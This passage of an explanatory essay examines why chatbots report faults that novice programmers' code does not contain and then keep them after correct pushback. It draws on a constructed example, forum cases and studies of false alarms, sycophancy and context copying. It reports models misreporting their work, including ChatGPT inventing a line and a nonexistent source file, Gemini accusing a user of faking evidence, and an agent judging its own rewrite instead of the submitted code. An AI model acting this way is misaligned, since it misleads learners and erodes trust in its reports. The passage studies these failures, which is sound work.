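# When a chatbot insists on a fault that is not in the code: wrong diagnoses, user pushback and novice programmers

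## What it means for a chatbot to insist on a fault that is not there

People learning to program often show their code to a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and ask what is wrong with it. Sometimes the chatbot reports a phantom fault, meaning one that the program does not contain. If the learner correctly objects, the chatbot may withdraw the report, or it may apologise and repeat it. The repetition is a particular problem for novices (people in a first programming course or at a similar level) because they have little experience with which to question a confident explanation.

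### A constructed conversation

The conversation in this example is constructed; no real learner or chatbot produced it. A beginner has written a short Python program to average some test scores:

```python
def average(scores):
    total = 0
    for score in scores:
        total = total + score
        return total / len(scores)

print(average([70, 80, 90]))
```

A learner expects her program to print 80, but it prints about 23.33. She pastes the code into a chatbot and asks why. The chatbot answers that the program defines `average` twice, that the second definition overrides the first, and that she should delete one of them. She looks through her six lines of code and replies that there is only one definition. The chatbot apologises for the confusion, thanks her for checking, and repeats that the second definition overrides the first.

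The real fault is that the `return` line is inside the loop. Python uses indentation to decide which lines belong to a loop, and `return` is indented too far. A `return` ends the function at once, so on the first pass, when the total is 70, the function divides 70 by 3 and returns 23.33 without adding the 80 or the 90. If the learner moves `return` four spaces to the left, level with `for`, the loop finishes first and the function divides the full total of 240 by 3 to get 80.

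The chatbot's explanation is wrong but plausible. In Python, a `def` line creates a function and attaches it to a name. If a later `def` uses the same name, Python attaches the name to the new function and gives no warning. A beginner who pastes in a corrected version of a function but leaves the old one further down the file will run into this. GitHub's *Conflicting function declarations*, a help page for the code checker CodeQL, describes the same problem in JavaScript.

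"Defined twice" can be the right diagnosis even when the code on the screen shows a single definition. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Experiencing Decreased Performance with ChatGPT-4*, a user had an error message from PHP, a language in which declaring the same function twice is an error. The file named in the message contained the function once. ChatGPT-4 answered that two other files were each including that file, so PHP loaded the definition twice. The user accepted that explanation but had many complaints about the rest of the answer. So a learner who can find only one `def average` still has some reason to doubt what she sees. In her case the doubt is misplaced, because the whole program is in front of her and it loads no other file.

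### How a chat model writes its reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a large neural network trained to predict how a text continues. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of these rounds.

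A model's context is all the text it receives before it replies. This includes the user's messages, any pasted code, the model's own earlier answers, and usually some instructions from the company that the user never sees. Once the learner objects, the context contains her program, the chatbot's statement that there are two definitions, and her statement that there is one. The model generates its next reply as a continuation of all three.

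Nothing in this process runs the program. Python would execute the six lines and produce 23.33, while the model predicts text about them. That text is often a correct account of what Python would do, but in a plain chat it comes only from prediction. Many products also give the model tools, such as a web search or a place to run code, and add what the tool returns to the context.

Chatbots don't always use the tools they have, though. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) gives an example from web search. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the magazine WIRED asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT answered that it had not happened. Two days after the attack, the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. The underlying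 model had probably not changed in so short a time, so CJR attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Chatbots that can run code may well be similarly inconsistent about doing so, even for six lines of Python.

### Hallucination, pushback and sycophancy

A model hallucinates when it makes a fluent statement that neither its input nor the facts support. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026), a paper on invented code libraries, starts from a textbook definition by Dan Jurafsky and James Martin, "a response that is not faithful to the facts of the world", and counts whatever the user has supplied among those facts. The second definition of `average` is a hallucination in this sense because the learner's code contradicts it. The paper does not count every error as a hallucination, and treats a syntax error in code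 that a model writes as more like a mistake in grammar. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) also distinguishes hallucinating from repeating a source's error. In one example he discusses, a chatbot's wrong answers were accurate summaries of web pages that were wrong.

Phantom faults of different kinds turn up in real code review. *HalluJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations in automated reviews, lists unfounded bug reports as one form of hallucination in software work. In its example, a small change to a Java program replaces an ordinary request for a user's record with one that runs in the background. The model's comment warns of SQL injection, an attack in which hostile input ends up inside a database command, but the changed lines contain no database command.

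*A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025), which describes a code reviewer built for a large company codebase, reports a subtler mistake. The model warned of a possible memory leak in a line of C++ that used the word `new`, which normally sets aside fresh memory. But the line used a special form, "placement new", which builds an object in memory that the program already has, so the usual conclusion was false. Refuting this warning takes some knowledge of C++, whereas a reader can refute the invented second function by counting.

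Squires (2025), in *AI code review*, reports a case from the programming language Swift that falls somewhere between the two. His code had two properties with similar names, only one of which could be empty. The review bot advised him to guard against an empty value in the other. His post is a scathing complaint about the tool rather than a test of it, but he remarks that as a student or an intern he might have believed the bot because it wrote with such assurance. Researchers call acting on a model's wrong advice overreliance.

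Two more terms describe verdicts on a whole program. A false alarm is a verdict that correct code is faulty, and a miss is a verdict that faulty code is correct. The chatbot in the constructed conversation makes neither error. It says the program has a fault, which is true, so its answer would pass a test that scored only the verdict. But the learner asked for a diagnosis, and the chatbot's diagnosis is wrong.

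Pushback is a user's message disputing what the model has said, with or without evidence. Models are better known for giving in to it too easily, a form of sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, a news page from the Rochester Institute of Technology, gives an example. When asked whether the film *Good Will Hunting* has a scene that refers to Adolf Hitler, a chatbot will most likely answer, correctly, that it does not. If the user then suggests otherwise, many models agree and make up the scene.

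The learner with the `average` program sees the opposite behaviour. The cases differ in whether the model's first answer was right and in what the model does after pushback.

| | After pushback, the model holds to its answer | After pushback, the model gives in |
|---|---|---|
| **The model was right** | It keeps a correct answer against a mistaken objection | Unsupported yielding, if the user offered no evidence (the *Good Will Hunting* scene) |
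| **The model was wrong** | **Persistence: the subject here** (the second `average`) | Justified revision, if the user's evidence led it to the right answer |

Persistence is keeping a wrong answer after a correct objection. Unsupported yielding is giving up a correct answer because the user objects without evidence. Justified revision is replacing a wrong answer with the right one after being given evidence.

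The table sorts outcomes but doesn't show what caused them. Suppose the chatbot had dropped its claim about a second definition as soon as the learner wrote "no". It might have reread the code and found only one `def` line, or it might equally have agreed with her because it would agree with anyone who objected. That habit would have given her the right result this time, but it would hurt her when she was wrong. A single conversation rarely shows which of these happened. The learner also needs more than a retraction, because her program still prints 23.33.

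### Documented cases

Most published examples of chatbots persisting in a wrong diagnosis are anecdotes. People post the conversations that went wrong, and nobody counts the rest, so the posts show that chatbots sometimes reject valid corrections, but not how often. Only controlled tests can measure the rates of false alarms and persistence.

The most famous case did not involve code. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a founding member of OpenAI, had access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. He told the model that it was 17 November 2025, but its training data ended in 2024 and it would not accept the date. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* (2025), a reprint of a TechCrunch article, Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results. The model treated this evidence as further proof of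 a trick, accusing him of uploading AI-generated fakes and describing "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model found the date, accepted it and apologised. The press coverage, including a summary in Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025), is based on Karpathy's own account of one session.

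An earlier episode with Gemini 2.5, recorded in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, is less famous but much closer to the learner's situation. In April 2025 a user was working with the model on a script whose output carried that month's dates. The model said the dates were far in the future and blamed the clock on the user's machine. When the user questioned this, the model apologised for a complete error, then said that April 2025 was only about a year away. The user wrote that today *was* 3 April 2025. The model replied that its internal system clock showed 2024, and suggested again that the user's machine might have its clock set wrong. Another participant pointed out that the model had no such clock. As in the constructed conversation, the model had apologised without giving up its claim, and here the claim was about a fault in the user's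 own system. A third participant described a chatbot that keeps blaming a wrong date for a problem with a Windows network, so that the user looks for the cause of the wrong date without realising at once that the chatbot has only assumed it.

ChatGPT users reported similar arguments in 2026. In *ChatGPT Tried To Gaslight Me and Flamed Out*, Gurko (2026) describes mentioning Zohran Mamdani as mayor of New York, to which ChatGPT answered that the mayor was Eric Adams. It conceded only after a long quarrel. When Gurko later showed it an article he had written about the quarrel, ChatGPT replied that Adams was the mayor and that the article was unfit to publish. In *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, the blogger named CNN, Al Jazeera, NPR and several other sources for Maduro's capture. ChatGPT answered that the list might come from a faulty search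 summary or from spoofed pages.

These replies were wrong, but some of the suspicion behind them is defensible. The events came after the model's training data, anyone can type a list of news outlets, and a model that accepted every surprising claim would be worse. That defense doesn't apply in the learner's case, because her whole six-line program is in the context and the model doesn't have to take anything on trust. The arguments about dates and mayors are therefore only a rough guide to arguments about code.

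A report on OpenAI's forum, *GPT inserted false content + invented source during editing task*, is a better match, because that dispute was also about what a text in the conversation contained. While helping a user edit a document, ChatGPT-4o added a line of dialogue and said it had already been there. When the user challenged this, it cited a nonexistent reference file as the source. It acknowledged only later that it had invented both the line and the file. The user has a theory about which phrase in the instructions caused this, but a single session can't confirm it.

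One documented case comes close to phantom duplication. In *Duplicate message content being sent?*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user had selected a whole file and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether it noticed any issues. The model replied that the file's content was duplicated in the message, probably because of a copying mistake. When the user asked what it meant, the model withdrew the remark and explained that it had received the same file in two code blocks with different labels. If that is right, Cursor had sent the file twice and the model was wrong only about who was responsible, so its original remark is hard to call a hallucination. The evidence for the double sending is weak, because it comes from the model's own explanation. But another Cursor user, in *Context duplication wastes tokens*, reports finding repeated blocks in the model's input, so the idea is at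 least plausible, and a learner who sees one copy of her file in the editor would have no way of knowing that it had been sent twice.

In that case, a simple question made the model back down. There seems to be no public report of a chatbot that kept asserting a duplicate definition after the user correctly denied it.

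## How a model comes to report a fault in correct code

Researchers have measured fairly well how often models report faults in correct code. They give a model a task description and a program that solves the task, then ask whether the program is correct, so every "no" is a false alarm.

### How often models reject correct programs

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) used three public collections of short programming tasks. HumanEval and MBPP contain small Python exercises with tests, and QuixBugs contains classic algorithms with known bugs. Each task had a correct program and a faulty one, so they could count false alarms on the correct programs and missed bugs in the faulty ones. Five models judged more than 1,400 programs without running any of them.

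Each model worked under three prompts. The first asked whether the code met the requirement and allowed only a yes or a no. The second also asked for a short explanation. The third, which Jin and Chen call the full prompt, asked the model to explain any "no" and then to supply corrected code. These are the results on HumanEval:

| Model | False alarms: yes or no | False alarms: explain | False alarms: explain and fix | Misses: yes or no | Misses: explain | Misses: explain and fix |
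|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.7% | 6.1% |

GPT-4o changed the most. It rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs under the yes-or-no prompt and 120 under the full prompt, though with the full prompt it also caught the 4 faulty programs it had previously missed. On MBPP, its false alarm rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%.

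The other models' results are less consistent. Gemini and Mistral raised slightly fewer false alarms when they only had to explain, and Mistral's misses doubled. Claude's rise is modest in this table, but elsewhere Jin and Chen report 46.0% for what looks like the same full-prompt setting, so I would not rely on the exact figure. All five models raised more false alarms on HumanEval with the full prompt than with the plain question.

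The experiment doesn't test whether reasoning about code makes models report faults that aren't there, because even the longer prompts asked for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards. A model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the verdict cannot have influenced it. The difference was in the request the model read before giving its verdict. In Mahmud's *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test on hardware designs, asking for the reasoning before the verdict brought a larger improvement than any other change in the study.

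### The reasons the models gave

Jin and Chen also sorted the explanations behind 4,190 false alarms. Nearly half (48.2%) were broad claims that the program's logic was wrong or lacked a step, often without an example of an input on which the program would fail. In 14.1%, the model added a requirement that was not in the task description. In another 13.2%, it alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as `<` where the code needed `<=`, and in 11.7% it misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

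An invented second definition of `average` is a false statement about what the code contains, and none of these categories quite fits it. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) include such a category in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. They tested eight models, the best of which was GPT-4-turbo, and read a random sample of 15 false alarms from each. The most common cause, at 33%, was hallucination, in which the model criticised statements that did not appear in the function or complained that the function lacked something it had. In another 19%, the model misunderstood a statement that was there. The sample is small and the models are old, but the study is better evidence than forum posts that such blatant phantom faults occur.

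GPT-4-turbo rejected 28% of the correct Java functions and 54% of the correct Python ones. Crupi and colleagues took functions that it had accepted and rewrote them without changing what they did, for example by renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the rewritten Python ones, so at least some of its verdicts depended on how the code looked. This is a problem for beginners, because their correct programs often look unusual.

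### Were the "correct" programs correct?

A reported fault is a false alarm only if the program is correct, and Jin and Chen concede that some of the supposedly correct programs in their benchmarks may not be. Many task descriptions are also imprecise. One MBPP exercise asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, but its example gives 4 for an input of 5, although 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5. The supposedly correct program also wrongly returns 6 for an input of 7, so a model that rightly rejects it loses a point.

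Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, audited the programs and repeated the experiment in November 2026. The audit found that the verification code for MBPP defined its tests but never called them. The 533 pairs of MBPP programs covered only 91 distinct tasks, so one wrong label could be counted many times. On HumanEval, 17 of the 164 programs labelled correct failed a stronger set of tests.

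Farrag then examined 135 programs that had passed the audit but that at least one of six newer models had rejected under the full prompt. Of these, 77 had a real defect and 29 had an ambiguous description. Only 23 had no problem that the search could find. Many of the defects, such as an integer too large for Java to store, would never come up in a beginner's exercise, but a model that reports one is still reporting a real defect.

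Loose descriptions and bad labels inflate the rejection rates but don't fully account for them. If GPT-4o rejected all 17 of the HumanEval programs that failed the stronger tests, and did so for good reasons, that would remove 17 of its 43 rejections under the yes-or-no prompt, but only 17 of its 120 under the full prompt. Farrag's later searches found more defects, so 17 is too low, but even adding all 79 found across every collection would leave some of the 120 unexplained.

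The newer models account for a larger part of the difference. Farrag tested six: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. With the original programs, labels and scoring, they raised false alarms on 14.9% of the correct programs under the yes-or-no prompt and 20.3% under the full one, compared with averages of 41.9% and 60.7% for Jin and Chen's five models. The labels were the same, so they can't explain that drop, though Farrag also changed some settings along with the models. Removing programs with known defects lowered the rates to 3.7% and 5.9%, with misses at about 1%. These last figures may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected.

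So the original finding still holds, but in a much weaker form, and the models differ widely. On the audited programs, before the later corrections, GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4% under the full prompt and GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5.2%. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%, while the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%. Hardware code seems harder. Farrag reports that the twelve current models in *RTLReviewBench* rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs, though all but one missed very few faulty ones.

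### How far to trust a reported fault

A false-alarm rate is the share of correct programs that a model rejects. A learner who has just received a bad verdict needs a different number, the chance that the verdict is true. This depends on how many of the programs she shows the model are faulty in the first place:

chance that a reported fault is real = faulty programs reported ÷ all programs reported

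Students who test their exercises before asking a chatbot to check them might submit 800 correct programs for every 200 faulty ones. At GPT-4o's HumanEval rates under the yes-or-no prompt, the model would reject 210 of the correct programs (26.2%) and 195 of the faulty ones (97.6%), so about 48% of its 405 fault reports would be real. Under the full prompt, it would reject 586 correct programs and all 200 faulty ones, and only about 25% of its reports would be real.

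| Rates used | Correct programs reported | Faulty programs reported | Reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes or no (Jin and Chen) | 210 | 195 | 48% |
| GPT-4o, explain and fix (Jin and Chen) | 586 | 200 | 25% |
| Six 2026 models, yes or no (Farrag) | 30 | 198 | 87% |
| Six 2026 models, explain and fix (Farrag) | 47 | 198 | 81% |

The last two rows use the corrected labels. With the audited labels, which still count some defective programs as correct, the shares are 70% and 61%. Under both sets of labels, a "no" from a current model deserves far more attention than one from GPT-4o did, but it is still wrong often enough to be worth checking.

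The result depends as much on the assumption of 800 correct programs as on the model. If half the programs are faulty, even GPT-4o's fault reports under the full prompt are real 58% of the time. The calculation doesn't help the learner with the `average` program, because she already knows her code is faulty and needs the right diagnosis.

### Results on students' own programs

The worst results come from a very small model. Azaiz, Kiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Open, Small, Rigmarole*, tested Llama 3.2 3B, which runs on an ordinary computer, on 55 real submissions to a first-year Java course in Munich. They asked it three times for feedback on each. It recognised a correct program as correct only 16% of the time, and none of the 165 feedback texts was entirely right. (In an earlier study, students reviewing each other's code had managed 42%.)

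Some of the model's false error reports were harmless nonsense, such as advice to write the class in font size 12. But it also reported missing semicolons directly after `if` and `while`, where the programs needed none. In Java, a semicolon right after a `while` loop's condition gives the loop an empty body, so a student who followed this advice could turn a working loop into one that never ends.

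Larger models do much better at finding real faults. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave 13 models faulty C++ programs from a teaching platform at a Beijing university and asked for a ranked list of suspicious lines. They defined the faulty line as the one line the student had changed to make the program work. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, ranked this line first in 289 of 503 programs (57%) and in the top five in 89%. GPT-4o ranked it first in 177 (35%).

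On C programs from programming competitions, the reasoning model o3 did about as well as GPT-4o, and each ranked the right line first in only about 100 of 503 programs. A wrong first choice does not always mean a phantom fault, because a programmer can often fix a bug in more than one place. But a learner who read only the top suggestion would quite often have started with a line that was fine.

Other studies of beginners' bugs have found similar results. In *Debugging Without Error Messages* (Salmon, Hammer and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 explained errors in school students' programs without being given the error message, and raters found 29.2% of the explanations misleading. In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026), the three best of ten models had success rates above 60% at repairing logical errors in students' code. *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* (Mhatre,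 Nader and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 could identify nearly all of seven typical beginner mistakes in C++.

Apart from the test of Llama 3.2 3B, these studies used only faulty programs, which is a weakness because a model that finds fault with everything would not be marked down. Farrag's experiment avoids this problem and has the most encouraging results on diagnosis. Under the full prompt, its six models correctly rejected a faulty program in 3,643 reviews. Their explanations identified the planted fault in 99.5% of those reviews and blamed a different one in only 4. The explanations were graded by other models, which were given the correct program and passed a set of control questions.

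That looks like a direct measurement of the chatbot's error in the constructed conversation. On this evidence, a wrong diagnosis of a faulty program is now very rare for short functions. I expect it to be more common in real use, because Farrag's models received a written requirement with each program, whereas learners often paste in code without saying what it should do. The models in Xu and colleagues' study had to infer each program's purpose from the code.

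### Why a model reports a fault that is not there

The wording of the request is the best-tested cause. The full prompt mentions explanations and fixes, and every model in both experiments rejected more correct programs under it on average. For the 2026 models the increase was 5.4 percentage points on the audited programs and 2.2 with the corrected labels, so the effect is real but no longer large. The reason for it is less certain. The wording may lead models to expect a fault or, as Jin and Chen suggest, to apply a stricter standard of review.

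Neither experiment used the question that learners actually ask, "What is wrong with my code?" That question presupposes a fault, while the full prompt asks for a fix only if the model judges the code incorrect. Azaiz and colleagues' prompt, which told the model to find "all kinds of errors", is closer to the learner's question, but they did not compare it with a neutral prompt. Farrag also cites work by Mao and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents damaged correct work after being told it was faulty. I suspect that the learner's question causes more false alarms than the full prompt does, and someone could test this in an afternoon.

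A second possible cause is that a model in a plain chat doesn't run the code. Running it would at least show the model that a correct program gives the correct output. Jin and Chen removed many false alarms by running each proposed fix alongside the original program. But when Farrag showed the models what the program returned on the examples in the task description, false alarms fell by only 1.5 points, and with the corrected labels the change was too small to distinguish from zero. This makes sense if the remaining objections concern inputs that the examples don't cover.

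Being able to run code may not help either, if the model runs the wrong code. Farrag gave 300 HumanEval programs to OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, with permission to execute Python. The agent used commands in 171 cases. In 168 of them it replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. It ran the program it was supposed to be judging just once. It caught every faulty program but also rejected 18.2% of the correct ones. Running its own version could not show the agent whether the original needed fixing. The test covered one agent at one setting, so the result is weak evidence about agents in general.

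The third explanation, still a conjecture for code review, is that training rewards guessing. Suppose a training exercise awards one point for the right diagnosis and nothing for any other answer. A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing, and zero by answering that it can't tell. Over many exercises, training therefore favours the guess. If a wrong diagnosis lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and "I can't tell" would be the better answer. Kalai and colleagues make this argument about factual questions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and it extends naturally to a question like "why does this print 23.33?"

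This explanation works less well for yes-or-no verdicts, because "correct" is just as much a guess as "faulty", so something else must lead models to favour "faulty". Jin and Chen suggest that models treat the fact that a mistake is common, such as an error at a boundary, as proof that the code contains it. People also mostly post code online when it doesn't work, so replies to code in the text models learn from usually name a fault, and this may contribute too. None of these experiments varied a model's training, so they can't confirm any of these explanations.

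The last explanation is specific to phantom duplication. The context of a long conversation may contain several copies of the code. A learner pastes in her program, the chatbot prints a corrected version, and she pastes in the program again after changing a line. The context now has three lines that begin `def average`, although her file has one. A model that reports a duplicate definition is then correctly describing the conversation rather than the file. The messages are labelled by speaker, but nothing marks which copy is current, so the model has to infer this from their order and from what the learner writes. Software can also add a duplicate copy without the user's knowledge, as may have happened to the Cursor user whose file arrived twice.

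I find this plausible, but the evidence above can't settle it. Each program in those experiments appeared only once, in a fresh request, so repeated copies did not cause the false alarms. A direct test would place the same correct function in a conversation once, twice and five times, and ask each time how many definitions the learner's file contains. If the model reported nonexistent duplicates more often as the copies accumulated, that would support the explanation.

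It also can't explain the chatbot's first answer in the constructed conversation, because the learner had pasted the program only once, unless the software silently sent it twice. It could help explain later answers, because if the chatbot prints a "corrected" program along with its diagnosis, the context contains a second definition of `average` from then on.

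## Why a model keeps a wrong diagnosis after the user corrects it

After the learner objects, the model bases its next reply on her code, its own earlier claim and her denial. The code and the denial make it less likely to say that `average` is defined twice, but its earlier claim makes it more likely to say so again.

### How a claim in the context helps to repeat itself

Language models are good at copying. Researchers have found components in them, called induction heads, that detect when the current words have appeared earlier and make whatever followed them then more likely to follow again. This usually helps, for example by keeping a variable's name the same throughout a program. But suppose the chatbot's first reply said "the second definition of `average` overrides the first". When its second reply reaches the words "the second definition of", the same ending becomes more likely,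 whether or not it is true.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this effect in agents, systems in which a model calls software tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. When a call fails, an agent normally adds the call and its error message to the context so that the model will try something else. Gumaan compared how likely a model was to write the same call before and after this record entered the context.

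The record of a failed call made all six models tested more likely to repeat it. Each token of the call became about 2.8 times as probable on average. Among four candidate calls, one of them correct, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%. Most of the increase remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the system had recorded the call, and the presence of the call accounted for 83% of the effect. In the tool-calling test, the error message raised the probability slightly further, perhaps because it repeated the tool's name and the faulty argument.

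A second test, on program repair, is closer to the learner's case. It gave three of the models a Python function with one planted bug, followed by Python's real error output. Here the error output did push the models away from the faulty program, but only slightly. Having the program in the context typically had an effect about 61 times as large.

A second failure of the same call made another repeat even more likely, as did an error message that quoted the call. An instruction not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability. If chat works the same way, each reply that restates the false claim adds another copy of it to the conversation and makes the model more likely to repeat it. A learner who quotes the claim to deny it would have the same effect.

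The largest of these models, though, had only 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), probably far fewer than a commercial chatbot has. Within each family, the larger model copied less, but Gumaan argues against extrapolating that trend to big models. The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't show how strong the mechanism is in a current chatbot.

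Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found a related bias in larger models. They mainly used Gemma 3 12B, which has 12 billion parameters, and asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt gave Gemma another model's advice and supposed accuracy, and let Gemma change its answer. Half of these prompts showed Gemma's first answer, and the other half replaced it with "xx".

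Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% with the first answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep their first answer when it was visible.

Gemma's second answer still depended on the question and was not just a copy of its first. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by asking which of two numbers was even, a question Gemma always got right, and replacing its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma reversed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its own correct ones. Counting the `def` lines in a six-line program is about as easy as telling odd from even, which suggests that a model will usually stop claiming there is a second `average` when it gets another chance. But there could still be quite a few failures, since Gemma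 kept about a quarter of the planted answers.

### Earlier replies can weaken the effect of the evidence

The learner's code stays in the context throughout the argument, whereas a conversation about a city's latitude contains nothing that would settle the question. In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) tested models on video frames that also stayed in the context throughout. They showed models 24 frames from a video and asked them to identify an object or a moment from a set of true clues, given either in one message or one at a time, with a reply from the model after each. Across 18 models, average accuracy was 50.0% when the clues came in a single list and 39.3% when the same clues were spread over a conversation.

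Suresh and colleagues then edited the recorded conversations of six models. Deleting a model's earlier replies raised its accuracy by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. Replacing them with a wrong guess lowered accuracy, by 2.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 28.9 points for the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

They also greyed out the frames that contained the relevant evidence and measured how much more this lowered scores than greying out the same number of other frames. The more a model relies on the evidence, the larger this difference should be. Across seven models, it averaged 15.0 points when everything came in one message and 5.7 points in a conversation. Deleting the models' own replies from the conversation raised it to 13.7 points, so the replies had made the final answers depend less on the video. For the reasoning model o3, however, the difference fell only from about 19 points to about 16.

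If the same happens with code as with video, a chatbot that has already explained the second `average` will base its next answer more on that explanation and less on the six lines of code. The effect may well be weaker for code, since models read short programs much more reliably than they interpret video. Nobody objected to the models' answers in this experiment, so it measured the influence of earlier replies without pushback.

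Removing the model's earlier replies from the context would remove the wrong diagnosis, but it would also make the user's correction hard to interpret. "There is only one definition" makes little sense without the claim it denies. In ordinary text chats, removing earlier replies often does little harm. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that models can often reply about as well with much less of the conversation, and that 36.4% of the turns in real conversations are largely self-contained.

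### What the correction contains

Of these studies, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) has the test closest to code diagnosis. It used 500 hard prompts, including software, mathematics and logic problems, along with o3's answers. Gemini 3 Flash inserted a small error into each answer, such as a reversed condition or the wrong library name. A model then had to improve the faulty answer, either with no feedback or with a message from a simulated user that supplied the fix, named the problem, or said only that the answer was wrong.

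| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Supplies the fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even telling a model only that it was wrong helped a little, and more specific feedback helped more. Gemini fixed most of the errors with no feedback, presumably because the request to improve the answer made it look for faults. Qwen3-8B failed to fix about one error in five even when the feedback included instructions for fixing it. A stronger Gemini model did the scoring, and its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators. The test was easier for the models than the learner's conversation would be, because the errors were planted rather than reached through the models' own reasoning.

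Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that a bare denial works much less well on factual questions. Tran separated the user's disagreement from the answer the user names, which corrections usually combine. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions, getting 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued the same conversations with different second messages.

| Second message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
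|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer, without disagreeing | 57 | 10 |
| Disagrees and states the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer, without disagreeing | 1 | 77 |

After a bare denial, the model abandoned 71 correct answers, which is unsupported yielding, and repaired only 12 wrong ones. Naming the right answer accounted for nearly all the improvement, whether or not the user also disagreed. (Most of the 15 losses in the fourth row are scoring artefacts.) The model also adopted wrong answers readily, so this test can't show whether it recognised the right ones as right or just copied them.

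Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two of the 81 wrong answers, and asking the original question in a new chat corrected none. This is evidence against the idea that models persist only because they copy their earlier answers, since a new chat contains none to copy. The model repeated its mistakes because of what it had learned in training.

Similarly, in Gumaan's experiment, the share of failures that were exact repeats rose from 31% to 80% when the agent deleted each failed call before trying again. The software always chose the most likely token, so an identical context led to an identical call. A model can therefore repeat a wrong diagnosis either by copying it from the conversation or by drawing the same conclusion from the code again.

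Tran also tested real evidence by adding one sentence from a relevant document to the conversation. Across four models, sentences that contained the right answer repaired 67% to 76% of the persistent errors. Sentences without it repaired at most 12% under the main scoring method, and they lowered accuracy on questions the models had previously answered correctly from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

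The two studies disagree about how much telling a model only that it is wrong helps, probably because the errors were of different kinds. A model that doesn't know a trivia answer won't find it by rereading the question, but it can find a reversed condition by rereading the text. It can also check the false claim about `average` by reading. Tran's models were also fairly small, none of them worked on code, and the second messages didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' figures are therefore the better guide for a short program.

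### Ten rounds of good feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether repeatedly explaining a mistake well eventually gets a model to correct it. The study ran three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the latter with and without extended reasoning, on nine tasks ranging from trivia to competition mathematics and five-digit multiplication. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. It had the correct answer and, for some tasks, the full solution, but a filter kept the final answer out of its feedback. Each model got up to ten rounds.

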